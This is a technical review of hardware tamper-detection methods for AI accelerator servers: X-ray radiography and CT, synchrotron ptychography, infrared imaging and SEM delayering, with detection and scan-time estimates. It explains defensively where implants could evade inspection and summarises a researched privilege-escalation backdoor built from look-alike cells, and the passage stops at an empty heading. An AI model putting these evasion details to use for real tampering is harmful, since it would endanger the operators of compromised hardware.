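Inspection software can allow for ordinary variation in parts by learning it from many good boards. In *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning*, Weiss (2025) did this with camera images and needed 20 to 100 reference boards. The software flagged a chip soldered on top of another and a wire added after production. Weiss, who works for the inspection company Cybord, reports detection accuracy above 99%. However, the detailed results are lower (96% precision and recall on clean boards) and measure how well the software finds ordinary components,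 not how often it catches tampering.

Weiss considers X-rays too expensive and slow for checking boards in real time on a busy production line. A camera is the better first test for visible surfaces. The same statistical method should work on X-ray images of what the camera misses, provided the reference boards have not been tampered with.

### Heat sinks, copper planes and stacked memory

The metal in AI servers makes them hard to X-ray. An accelerator needs thick copper planes in the board to carry its power and a large heat sink to cool it, and the heat sink is the worse obstacle. At 100 keV, a centimetre of solid copper passes 1.6% of the beam, so an exposure would have to be about 60 times longer to collect the same number of X-rays as without the copper. Asadizanjani and colleagues aimed to have 20 to 35% of the beam get through the object. By the NIST figures, 2.6 to 3.9 mm of copper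 alone would reduce a 100 keV beam to that range, so the board could absorb little more before too few X-rays got through. A centimetre of aluminium passes 63% of the beam at the same energy.

A technician can remove most heat sinks before the scan, but each one then needs fresh thermal paste, and the work can cause damage. The lid of a package is harder to remove. A copper lid 2 mm thick passes about 44% of a 100 keV beam, which is enough to image bumps and solder balls but not faint differences in silicon.

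The board's copper layers also make individual tracks hard to see. Each layer is often about 35 µm thick. Sixteen solid layers would remove about a fifth of the beam, and a single 35 µm track changes the remaining beam by 1.4%, no more than the noise in a pixel with 5,000 counts. The eye or an algorithm can still follow the track because it is a long continuous line, but in one flat image it crosses many others. Finding a rerouted inner track on a server board therefore requires CT or laminography.

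Dense metal also distorts three-dimensional images. It absorbs the lower-energy X-rays in the beam first, so the rest penetrates more easily the further it goes, an effect known as beam hardening. The usual reconstruction algorithm doesn't correct for this, so the change shows up in the image as a difference in material. When Walker X-rayed a copper bar, the detector's response did not match the bar's thickness. On a populated board, beam hardening causes ghosting and smearing next to the densest parts. An attacker who knew this would put an implant there, under a power component or a large connector.

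Stacked memory is difficult for a different reason, which is that a scan fine enough to show its small features covers only a small area. A scan with 5 µm pixels would show the bumps that join the dies as separate objects. With a detector 1,000 pixels wide, each scan covers 5 mm, so a stack a centimetre across needs about four scans and a whole package five centimetres across needs about a hundred, each lasting hours. Detectors with more pixels need fewer scans. Counting the layers of bumps should then reveal an extra die, but not a die swapped for another with the same thickness and bumps. The transistors are hundreds of times too small for this kind of scanner, and imaging them takes the nanometre-scale X-ray methods in the next part.

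### The method that counterfeit inspectors follow

SAE International's AS6171/5, *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods* (reaffirmed in 2022), gives electronics buyers a written procedure for X-raying suspicious electrical, electronic and electromechanical (EEE) parts. It covers film and digital radiography as well as CT.

The inspector checks whether the inside of the package, or the construction of the die, matches an exemplar (the "golden reference"). If no exemplar is available, the inspector compares the parts in a uniform batch with one another and with the part's technical data. A chip is suspicious if its die is smaller than those in the other chips or its wires lead to different pins. X-rays can also reveal damage from the heat or force used to remove a used chip from an old board.

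SAE International says its standard targets deliberate misrepresentation of a part, such as a counterfeiter putting a cheap die in an expensive package. The standard is less suited to catching tampering by a state, because a specially made die of the right size, with the wires in the right places, would match the exemplar in an X-ray. It is a good basis for catching substitutes that came through a dishonest dealer, but operators who adopt it shouldn't assume it will catch more than that.

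### Can the X-rays harm the hardware?

X-rays free electric charge inside a chip, which can alter data in flash memory because flash stores data as trapped charge. SAE International describes its method as non-destructive but says it "can be destructive for certain device types". In *Process for X-ray Inspection of Packaged Semiconductor Parts* (2021), the chipmaker NXP calls X-ray inspection invasive because it can shift a device's performance, and asks inspectors to control the dose.

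Published limits on X-ray doses differ by orders of magnitude. *Minimising radiation doses* gives approximate damage thresholds of 5,000 to 15,000 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) for flash memory and 15,000 to 50,000 rad for DRAM, a computer's working memory. Yet flash that stores three bits in each cell has shown errors after only 50 rad, which one real-time X-ray machine delivers in a few seconds. For two families of programmable chips, Microchip's *PCB Inspection Guidelines* set a limit of 15 rad, with a zinc filter, above which the chips may fail to program or to retain data. Storing several bits per cell leaves less margin for lost charge, which probably explains part of the gap. The figures also measure different things, since a chip can lose a stored bit long before it stops working.

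The most relevant experiment for memory next to a processor appears in SMT007 Magazine (2025). Engineers exposed a package with built-in DRAM to X-rays in steps of 50 rad and ran a memory test after each step. They found no errors at 350 rad, about three times the manufacturer's limit, but warned that the memory might be less reliable in the long term. The DRAM had no lid, so memory under a metal lid should receive a lower dose.

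The same engineers found that the dose rose in proportion to inspection time, which matters for CT scans that last hours. According to SMT007 Magazine, a copper filter cut the dose most but spoiled the image, while an aluminium filter gave useful protection and kept the image clear. The circuit board also absorbed a significant amount of radiation, so putting it between the source and the memory can help.

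An operator can manage most of this risk. Technicians can remove the solid-state drives before the scan, then read back the firmware chips afterwards and rewrite any that have changed. A server that has not yet been used also has no valuable data to lose. Repeat inspections are riskier because the dose adds up over the life of the machine, and nobody has shown how several long scans affect an accelerator's memory after years of heavy use.

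### Verdicts on the five kinds of change

Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured how well tamper detection works on realistic attacks. They also consider it an open question whether an attacker could make a malicious chip that looks identical to the real one under X-rays. The verdicts below are therefore based on the physics and on scans of untampered boards, not on measured detection rates.

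| Change | Would X-rays reveal it? | What would defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Component added to a board | Very likely, with a good reference image; radiography is often enough | Hiding it behind a heat sink or inside a crowded connector or power supply |
| Component substituted | Only if its package or die is built differently | A faithful copy, or the genuine part with other firmware |
| Board wiring altered | Likely with CT or laminography at a fine enough setting; radiography is unreliable on boards with many layers | A change smaller than normal manufacturing variation, or outside the region scanned |
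| Something added inside a package | Likely for a separate die with its own wires or bumps; doubtful for one thin die in a memory stack | Exchanging a die for one with the same size and connections |
| Circuitry altered on the die | No, with the scanners described here | The scale alone: the features are far below the scanner's resolution |

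## Can a modern chip be imaged down to its transistors without destroying it?

X-rays can show individual transistors in a recent processor, but researchers have done this only on a tiny piece of silicon that they first cut out of the chip. Ordinary laboratory scanners resolve a few tenths of a micrometre at best, far too coarse to show an accelerator's narrowest wires. Imaging those wires requires ptychography, an X-ray method that forms the image by computation instead of with a lens.

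### How ptychography works

No available X-ray lens can focus finely enough to show structures this small, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in EPFL's *X-ray world record*. Ptychography therefore uses optics only to confine the beam to a small spot, and calculates the image from how the sample scatters the beam.

The beam has to be coherent, meaning its waves stay in step across the whole spot. When it passes through wiring, waves from different edges interfere, and a detector behind the sample records the resulting speckles, called a diffraction pattern. Finer structures scatter X-rays at wider angles, so the outer parts of the pattern carry the finest detail.

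A motorised stage then shifts the sample by less than the width of the beam, and the detector records another pattern. This continues over a grid of overlapping spots. If *P* describes the beam and *O* describes how the sample changes it, the pattern at grid position *r*ⱼ is

*I*ⱼ = | *F*[ *P*(*r* − *r*ⱼ) · *O*(*r*) ] |²,

where *F* is the Fourier transform, which converts the wave leaving the sample into the wave arriving at a distant detector. The detector counts X-rays, so it measures the strength of the wave but loses its phase, the point that the wave has reached in its cycle. Without the phases, a single pattern could come from many different samples.

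The overlap makes it possible to recover them. An algorithm starts with a guess for *P* and *O* and calculates the wave that should reach the detector. It keeps the calculated phases, replaces the calculated strengths with the measured ones, and works backwards to a better guess. Since every part of the sample lies under several spots, the algorithm must find one image that fits all their patterns. Many rounds of this produce a sharp flat image. The researchers then turn the sample, repeat the scan from many angles and combine the flat images into a three-dimensional one, as in CT.

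According to Paul Scherrer Institut's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming*, the resolution depends on how wide an angle the detector covers, how noisy the patterns are and how accurately the stage positions the sample. The width of the beam and the size of the steps do not limit it.

This imaging is done at a synchrotron because it needs coherent X-rays, whose waves are in step. A synchrotron is a ring-shaped particle accelerator whose electrons give off very bright X-rays as magnets bend their path. An X-ray tube emits waves that are mostly out of step, and filtering out the unsuitable ones leaves too few to work with. Some laboratories have begun doing ptychography with smaller sources, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), but the chip results described here came from synchrotrons.

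### The 4 nm record

In 2024, Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland imaged a commercial chip from the 7 nm node at a resolution of 4 nm. The group's previous record, from 2017, was about 15 nm. For years it could barely improve on that because of what turned out to be a wobble in the X-ray beam. The wobble blurred the patterns during long exposures, and the group couldn't solve this with shorter exposures because they captured too few X-rays.

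According to EPFL, the team solved this by using a faster detector to take many short exposures at each grid point. Software worked out where the beam had been in each exposure and added together only those with the same position, a method the team called burst ptychography. The team also changed the reconstruction to handle samples up to ten times thicker than the depth over which the image would normally stay sharp. That depth shrinks with the square of the resolution, so without the change a finer image would have required a much thinner sample.

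The image was good enough to study the chip's design down to single transistors. Collecting the data took 40 hours, with the instrument gathering 14,000 resolution elements per second, 170 times the earlier rate.

The sample, however, was a pillar less than 5 µm across, which the researchers had cut out of the chip with a focused ion beam and mounted on a pin. Holler and his colleague Manuel Guizar-Sicairos write in *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging* that the X-ray measurement is non-destructive but the preparation is destructive. The pillar survives the scan, so a laboratory can examine it afterwards with other instruments, but this doesn't help someone who wants to run the chip.

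### Scanning a flat chip

Tomography needs a pillar because a flat chip, like a circuit board, blocks too much of the beam when it is nearly edge-on. If a chip of thickness *t* is tilted by an angle *α* from face-on, the beam has to cross a thickness of

*t*ₑ = *t* / cos *α*.

When the chip is tilted 80 degrees from facing the beam, the beam passes through nearly six times the chip's thickness. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) describes an instrument that avoids this by using laminography. The chip turns about an axis at 61 degrees to the beam, so the beam always crosses about twice the chip's thickness.

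In 2019 the PSI group used it on a chip from the 16 nm node, mounted whole. An overview scan covered 300 by 300 µm at a resolution of 500 nm and took 30 hours. The group then scanned a circle 40 µm across within that area at 19 nm, which took 60 hours and showed every layer of wiring.

Flat images can miss features of a chip. The researchers had put a cross-shaped marker on top of the chip to help them find the right region. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos recall that they couldn't see it at all in the flat projections, although they knew it was there. It appeared only in the three-dimensional reconstruction.

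Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2021), in *Chip Scan*, also tried the comparison an inspector would want to make. They replaced a small part of the layout file for the lowest wiring layer with a fake pattern and had software compare the file with the X-ray image. The software found the mismatch, and could also detect places where the metal was missing altogether. This is encouraging, but the researchers altered the reference rather than the chip, chose the alteration themselves, and give no detection rate or false alarm rate. A data centre would also lack the layout file.

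The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang argues in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) that ptychography would miss a Trojan made only by changing the doping. Holler and colleagues are more hopeful, because the microscope used for ptychography can also detect the characteristic X-rays that dopant atoms emit. They propose using these X-rays to distinguish types of transistor, but do not report testing the method on a chip with altered doping.

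The 2019 scan came closer to being non-destructive than the scan of the pillar, but the group still had to polish the silicon beneath the circuits down to 20 µm, because X-rays of the energy used for ptychography can penetrate about 100 µm at most. A finished processor die is usually several hundred micrometres thick. To scan an accelerator this way, an operator would have to take it off its board, remove the die from the package, grind most of the die away and then find a way to put everything back. The scanning range is also only 12 by 12 mm, too small for an accelerator die about 28 mm on each side.

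Radiation damage is another obstacle. Holler and colleagues write that it can limit the resolution, and that the sample may deform slightly during a scan at higher dose. Memory cells can lose data at doses far too low to deform anything, so a scanned chip may no longer work properly.

Huang raises the more practical objection that many people handle a chip on its way to and from a synchrotron, and someone could tamper with it or swap it after the scan. An operator would have to guard it for the whole journey.

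### How long would a whole die take?

Suppose an accelerator die has an area of 800 mm² and the scan must reach a depth of 10 µm, enough to cover the transistors and most of the wiring above them. The volume to be imaged is then 8 × 10⁹ µm³.

If a resolution element is a cube with 4 nm sides, the 2024 instrument covered

14,000 × (4 nm)³ ≈ 9 × 10⁵ nm³ per second,

or about 130 µm³ in 40 hours. The size of the sample supports this reading of "element": 130 µm³ would fill a pillar 5 µm wide and between 6 and 7 µm tall. With cubes half as wide, which is how finely image software often divides a volume, the scan would have covered a slice less than 1 µm thick.

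The whole die contains about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ such cubes. At 14,000 per second, scanning them would take roughly 280,000 years. Even at one byte per cube, the image would fill 125 petabytes.

A brighter X-ray source would shorten the scan. PSI's synchrotron, the Swiss Light Source, was being upgraded, with completion due in 2025, when Physics Today reported that the upgrade could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. Earlier, Holler and colleagues had estimated that better sources and optics together could deliver 10,000 times as many usable X-rays as they had in 2019. By their calculation, this would allow a scan of 1 mm² at 50 nm in under 30 hours.

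| Scan | Area or volume covered | Time for an 800 mm² die at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm, tomography (2024) | 130 µm³ in 40 hours | 280,000 years |
| 4 nm, forecast for the upgraded source | 130 µm³ in 1 hour | 7,000 years |
| 19 nm, laminography (2019) | A circle 40 µm across in 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| 500 nm, laminography (2019) | 300 by 300 µm in 30 hours | 30 years |
| 50 nm, laminography, forecast | 1 mm² in under 30 hours | Under 3 years |

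The times in the last column don't include the time needed to move the sample between regions or compute the image. They also assume that each instrument could hold such a large die.

Coarser scans are much faster because the number of X-rays needed rises steeply with resolution. In the *Chip Scan* forecast, the same 10,000-fold gain in X-rays would improve the resolution from 19 nm to only 2 nm in the same scan time, so the number needed grows with about the fourth power of the resolution. Scanning at 20 nm instead of 4 nm should therefore be about 600 times faster, as long as the supply of X-rays is the bottleneck. That would cut the scan time from 280,000 years to about 450, or to 11 with the upgraded source as well. But 20 nm is about the width of the narrowest wires, so adjacent ones would start to merge in the image. At 50 nm, only the coarser wiring higher up in the chip would be clear.

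The other way to save time is to scan less of the die. A square 100 µm on each side, one eighty-thousandth of the die, would take three and a half years at the 2024 pace, or about a month if the forecast for the upgrade holds. It would be worth scanning if the inspector had a reason to suspect it, or if it contained something an attacker would want, such as the circuit that checks firmware signatures. But inspectors often don't know in advance where the compromised features are, as Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits*.

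Scanning is faster if the sample keeps moving instead of stopping at every point. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) used this method in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* to record a cube 20 µm on each side in less than three hours. At that pace, scanning a whole die would still take more than 300 years, regardless of the resolution.

Software could reduce the data needed. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) proposes machine learning for this purpose, and Holler and colleagues suggest using design files and the known layered structure of chips. These shortcuts are reasonable for measuring a trusted chip but riskier for finding Trojans, because software that fills gaps in the data with the expected design may hide a change. An inspector would need to test any such method on chips with real alterations.

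The researchers have become more cautious. USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019) said that the technique would let companies scan chips to ensure that nobody had altered them, and a co-author imagined it contributing to a certification process. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues wrote that such methods "lack the necessary throughput for large-scale microchip inspection". They plan to save time and radiation by exploiting chips' flat layers, but throughput would need to increase by several orders of magnitude.

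### A tabletop alternative

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, has funded work on this kind of imaging without a synchrotron. Its Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics (RAVEN) programme funded an instrument built by NIST and Sandia National Laboratories. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) lists checking that chips from outside suppliers contain no unwanted structures as one of the instrument's uses.

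The instrument takes ordinary magnified X-ray shadows using a very small source very close to the chip. The researchers coat the back of the thinned chip with 100 nm of platinum and aim a scanning electron microscope's beam at the coating. The platinum emits X-rays from a spot about 100 nm wide, and they spread through the circuits to a detector outside. In the latest version, the source is about 10 µm from the wiring and 256 mm from the detector, for a magnification of about 25,000.

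Nakamura and colleagues demonstrated the method on a chip from the 130 nm node, a generation that entered production around 2001. They resolved features 160 nm wide in six layers. Their detector had 240 superconducting pixels that measured the energy of each X-ray, so they could pick out the X-rays that came from the platinum. The scan took more than 200 hours. The researchers estimated that an ordinary detector with millions of pixels would be about 850 times faster.

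Later work supported that estimate. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) scanned the same circuit with a commercial detector and collected 40 times as many X-rays in a twentieth of the time, an 800-fold increase in the collection rate. The scan covered about 25 by 10 µm in just over ten hours, and less than two hours of the data gave practically the same result. Its resolution was 75 to 80 nm, compared with the 300 nm to 1 µm they give for most commercial laboratory CT scanners.

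Even at the two-hour pace, imaging an 800 mm² die would take about 700 years, and the narrowest wires in an accelerator would still be far too small to see. Fonseca and colleagues expect their next version to double the resolution, to about 40 nm. Going further will be hard because a smaller source gives off fewer X-rays. Nakamura and colleagues suggest placing tiny metal targets on the chip and using an energy-measuring detector to identify which X-rays came from them.

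Here too, preparing the sample ruins the chip. For the demonstration, Szypryt and colleagues removed the upper wiring and ground the silicon to less than 9 µm. Removing the wiring isn't strictly necessary, but the silicon has to be thinned to bring the source close enough. They say that the chip stops working during preparation, and they call the method non-destructive because the measurement can be repeated. A buyer would normally take "non-destructive" to mean that the chip still runs.

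This makes the tabletop instrument an alternative to electron microscopy of opened chips, not a way to screen parts before installation. It is attractive because a laboratory can own one. A US government programme on measurement for chip manufacturing funded the 2026 work, and Fonseca and colleagues mainly discuss finding faults for chip manufacturers, who want results within about a day.

### Infrared light through the back of the chip

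Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Huang uses this in a method he calls IRIS ("Infra-Red, In-Situ"). Two infrared LEDs shine through the back of a chip, the light reflects off the lowest layer of metal, and a digital camera without its usual infrared filter takes the picture. At 1,000 nm, the silicon and the camera's weak sensitivity make the image about 100 times dimmer than one in visible light, but an exposure of several seconds makes up for this.

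This is the only method here that is non-destructive in the ordinary sense, because the chip stays on its board and still works afterwards. It works on packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed, including many flip-chip packages, in which the die lies face down. Accelerator dies are normally mounted this way, so a technician who removes the heat sink and any lid should in principle be able to photograph them. In a stack of high-bandwidth memory, though, the metal in the top die would hide the dies below.

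*IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on Huang's blog bunniestudios, describes an automated version of the technique that takes seconds per square millimetre and images a whole chip in minutes. At five seconds per square millimetre, an 800 mm² die would take just over an hour.

The wavelength of the light limits the resolution to about 1 µm. In a 130 nm chip, that gives a reasonable chance of counting individual logic gates. In a 22 nm chip, a gate can be as small as a few pixels, and the image can only rule out more hidden logic than a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each). bunniestudios expects that threshold to be in the hundreds of gates for the most advanced chips. The camera also shows little of the wiring above the first layer, so a foundry could reroute a signal there without changing the picture.

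Memory is easier to check because it forms large regular blocks. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang examined images of a 22 nm chip whose design is partly public. The images came from an expensive laser-scanning microscope, but he says even a basic home set-up would reveal an extra block of memory. He could count the columns in each block but not the rows. He says that if a foundry employee squeezed one extra row into an existing block, finding it would be "a coin toss". He estimates that an attacker could hide several kilobytes of memory if the chip were not imaged, but at most a few dozen bytes if it were.

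A few dozen bytes is still enough for a cryptographic key, so Huang combines the images with scan-chain tests, in which a tester loads patterns into the chip's registers and reads out the results. A Trojan would need extra circuitry to detect the test and return the correct results. Huang hopes to make the test so demanding that this circuitry would show up in the infrared, but he has not proved that it always would. Chipmakers would also have to release test patterns that they now keep secret.

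For a data centre, infrared imaging is best suited to finding a chip whose die differs from its neighbours'. A cheaper or specially made die would probably stand out even if its outline and bumps looked right on an X-ray. A Trojan on a current process node could easily be too small for the camera to resolve.

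## What does taking a chip apart and photographing its layers reveal?

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) can show every logic gate in a chip and the tiny contacts inside each one, at a resolution that infrared light can't reach. But its electrons penetrate only a thin layer of silicon, so a laboratory must first open the package and grind away most of the die, which permanently disables the chip. Software can then compare the SEM image with the layout file, one gate at a time.

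### From a packaged chip to a picture of every cell

Inspectors first have to expose the silicon. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues describe doing this with a smart card at the University of Florida. They cut the chip out of the plastic and dissolved the resin around it with fuming nitric acid. On an accelerator, removing the lid normally exposes the back of the die.

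The laboratory can then work from either side. From the front, technicians strip off the wiring one layer at a time and photograph each layer, which reveals the whole circuit. Each layer mixes metal with insulating material, so it is difficult to strip evenly, and technicians ruin many chips before they find the right recipe. Vashistha and colleagues estimate that full reverse engineering takes 50 to 100 samples and months of work.

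On the back of a chip, only silicon covers the transistors. Vashistha and colleagues thinned their die to 1 or 2 µm with a computer-controlled milling machine. A die bends as it gets thinner, so the machine kept measuring the curve and adjusting to it. They needed one sample and estimated that processing would take hours.

However, the back view shows little of the wiring. In *Trojan Scanner*, Asadi lists 14 published example Trojans and the layer each would change. Nine change the layer that holds the transistors. The other five only widen or narrow wires in the first metal layer, mostly to make the chip wear out early. A foundry could also reroute a signal in a higher metal layer without changing the transistor layer.

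To take a picture, the microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and counts the electrons that come back from each point. A beam at a higher voltage reaches deeper. At 5 kilovolts, Vashistha and colleagues saw the transistor areas, and at 10 kilovolts they also saw structures beyond them, including some metal. One picture covers only a small patch, so the microscope takes hundreds or thousands that overlap at the edges, and software stitches them together.

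Next, software aligns the stitched picture with the layout file. This is difficult because a chip photographed from below is a mirror image of its design, and small stitching errors add up. In the experiment described below, these errors made the rectangular chip look slightly trapezoidal, so the researchers had to correct the picture's perspective as well as shift and scale it.

The comparison relies on the fact that engineers build digital chips from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates. A cell library holds hundreds of types, and a chip may contain thousands of copies of one type. Filler cells, which do no computing, close the gaps between them. The layout file gives each cell's outline and type, so software can cut the picture into cells and check whether all cells of the same type look the same.

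### A blind test on four chips

The fullest public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which examined four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes. Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the researchers had the layout files, which outsiders almost never have.

The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead. Each file contains ten changes, according to the study's dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. Four replace a logic cell with a filler cell, so that the chip seems to have an extra logic cell. The other six replace one logic cell with another of the same size. The colleagues who searched for the changes didn't know where they were. Altering the file is a fair substitute for altering the chip, because the software only looks for differences between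 the two.

The searchers milled each chip from the back, etched away the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide and photographed the lowest layer. Software then checked for extra cells by looking for vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, in places where the file specified filler. It checked for exchanged cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of its type. Where two types looked too similar, it compared only the pattern of vias.

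| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Extra cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms, extra cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Exchanged cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, exchanged cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
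| Software time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, a strong result for a method that uses one layer and one sample. There were 517 false alarms across all four chips, a rate of about 0.015%. A person could check those in a day or so.

All three misses were exchanged cells on the 28 nm chip, the one closest to modern hardware. Six cells are too few to give a reliable detection rate for that node, since finding three of six is statistically compatible with any true rate from 12% to 88%.

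Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. A single speck or hair on the 28 nm chip can cover a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers expect better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for photographing chips. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk about the project, Walendy, e7p and Becker note that analyzing the pictures takes only ordinary computers.

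Puschner and colleagues placed their changes at random, and none was a working Trojan. *SEMBA* (2015) provides some evidence from a chip that was really altered. Its earlier method, which also used etching, an SEM and image alignment, distinguished the infected chip from a genuine one. Neither experiment shows how the method would perform against someone who chose changes to avoid detection.

### What finer pictures cost

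The time needed grows quickly as the pictures get better. In a table from Asadi's slides, SEM imaging of a 1.5 mm square die from the 130 nm node takes anywhere from one second to almost 31 days. The rows below are for pictures of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, so the size of a pixel is the width of the picture divided by 2,048.

| Width of one picture | Pixel size | Pictures needed | Time at 1 µs per pixel | Time at 100 µs per pixel |
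|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 µm | 730 nm | 1 | 6 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 500 µm | 240 nm | 9 | 54 seconds | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 100 µm | 49 nm | 225 | 22 minutes | 30 hours |
| 20 µm | 10 nm | 5,625 | 9 hours | 31 days |

Halving the pixel size quadruples the number of pixels and therefore the imaging time. Spending longer on each pixel reduces noise. Vashistha and colleagues tested how much these settings matter by editing Trojans into pictures of their smart-card chip and having software look for them. In the faster, noisier pictures, the software also flagged small spots where nothing had changed. They could remove these by filtering, but filtering out small differences may also remove a small enough Trojan.

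An accelerator die of 800 mm² has about 356 times the area of the die in the table. With 10 nm pixels, one microscope would take 139 days to photograph it at the fastest setting and 30 years at the slowest. At the pace of the 28 nm chip in the blind test, about 37 hours per square millimetre, it would take 3.4 years. The laboratory could shorten this a great deal by cutting the die into pieces and sharing them among several microscopes, but these times cover only one layer.

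That pace is also optimistic, because the accelerator's features are much smaller than those of a 28 nm chip. Its narrowest wires would be one or two pixels wide in an image with 10 nm pixels. The number of false alarms also grows with area. At the 28 nm chip's rate per unit area, there would be about 300,000, and a person spending one minute on each would need 5,000 hours to check them all.

Even so, this is far quicker than the 280,000 years estimated earlier for scanning a whole die at 4 nm with X-rays, mainly because the microscope photographs a surface instead of a volume. In Courbon's (2019) comparison of methods, X-ray imaging covers a few dozen cubic micrometres and ion-beam milling with an SEM covers hundreds, while photographing one layer covers the chip's full surface.

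### Different cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues could not say why the 28 nm chip was harder. Their images of it were noisier, but its cells might also look more alike. The difference matters to anyone budgeting for inspection, because a better microscope would fix only the noise.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same pictures to find out. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each cell type, they aligned 50 copies and kept only the vias that appeared in a majority. Noise and dirt differ between copies, so this removes most of them and leaves a clean pattern for that type.

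They then compared the patterns of cells that have the same width but do different things. If *A* and *B* are the sets of vias in two cell types, the similarity is

*s* = (vias that match) ÷ (all distinct vias in *A* and *B* together),

where two vias match if they lie within half of the smallest feature spacing of each other. A score of 1 means that the patterns are identical. In one example, 12 of 16 vias match, giving 0.75.

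The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the 90, 65 and 40 nm libraries and 0.5 in the 28 nm library. So the cells themselves are more alike at 28 nm, and cleaner pictures won't change that. Five pairs of cells scored 1 in the 28 nm library, compared with one pair each in the 90 and 40 nm libraries. No pair scored 1 in the 65 nm library, though the closest scored 0.97.

Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites. One common pair is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and the buffer, which passes the signal on unchanged. Another is XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they are the same. In the 40 nm pair, one cell always outputs 1 and the other always outputs 0. This helps an attacker, because reversing a signal is often the most damaging change they could make to it.

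Dorschel and colleagues also searched for the original changes again using the via patterns. Their software flags a cell if it resembles another type more closely than the type in the layout file. It found all 24 exchanged cells, including the three that the first search missed.

| Exchanged cells | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by Puschner and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
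| Missed by Dorschel and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms, Puschner and colleagues | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms, Dorschel and colleagues | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method raised fewer false alarms on the 90 and 28 nm chips, slightly more on the 40 nm chip and far more on the 65 nm chip. The paper's text reports an improvement on three of the four chips, but its figures show two. The 65 nm pictures contain bright flecks that the software mistook for vias. Matching whole pictures was less affected by them, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together. On a laptop, the 28 nm chip took just under a day of computing, mostly to locate vias, and a person needed another two to four hours to check the reference patterns.

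The zero misses were for 24 cells chosen at random. Dorschel and colleagues also tested what would happen if an attacker exchanged only the most similar cell types. Their method necessarily failed for pairs with identical patterns. At 65 nm, it missed about half of the exchanges for two of the ten closest pairs and about a fifth or fewer for the rest. The detection rate is therefore 100% against an attacker who chooses cells at random, but close to zero against one who uses the paper's results to choose which cells to exchange.

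Such an attacker could target about 9,600 cells on the 28 nm chip, less than 1% of the total. These cells belong to the nine types that make up the five pairs that look identical, so any of them could be replaced by the other type in its pair without changing the image.

To show the possible harm, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for an open-source processor core using only look-alike cells. It would make the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges, so ordinary software could read secret keys or bypass the firmware checks at start-up. They never manufactured it, but they could judge how it would look because the dataset already had pictures of nearly all the cells. The backdoor is always on, so someone would notice once a program reached memory that should have been closed to it. Dorschel and colleagues say a version that waited for a trigger would need many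 more exchanged cells, all of them look-alikes.

The proposed remedy is to leave the look-alike cells out of the design. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belongs there. For the 28 nm design, banning the nine look-alike types increased the area by 0.013%, power use by 0.022% and signal delay by 0.047%. These increases are so small that the designer of a security-critical chip has little reason not to ban them. A data centre can't make this change itself, and no later inspection can compensate if the designer didn't make it.

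These results depend on the quality of the images and on taking them from the back of the chip. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front might distinguish some pairs of cells, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to show little or no difference between the XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nm. They also predict that cells will look even more alike on newer nodes. They base this on only one 28 nm library, and nobody has published the same analysis for the nodes used in current accelerators, so the prediction is plausible but untested.

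### Changes to doping

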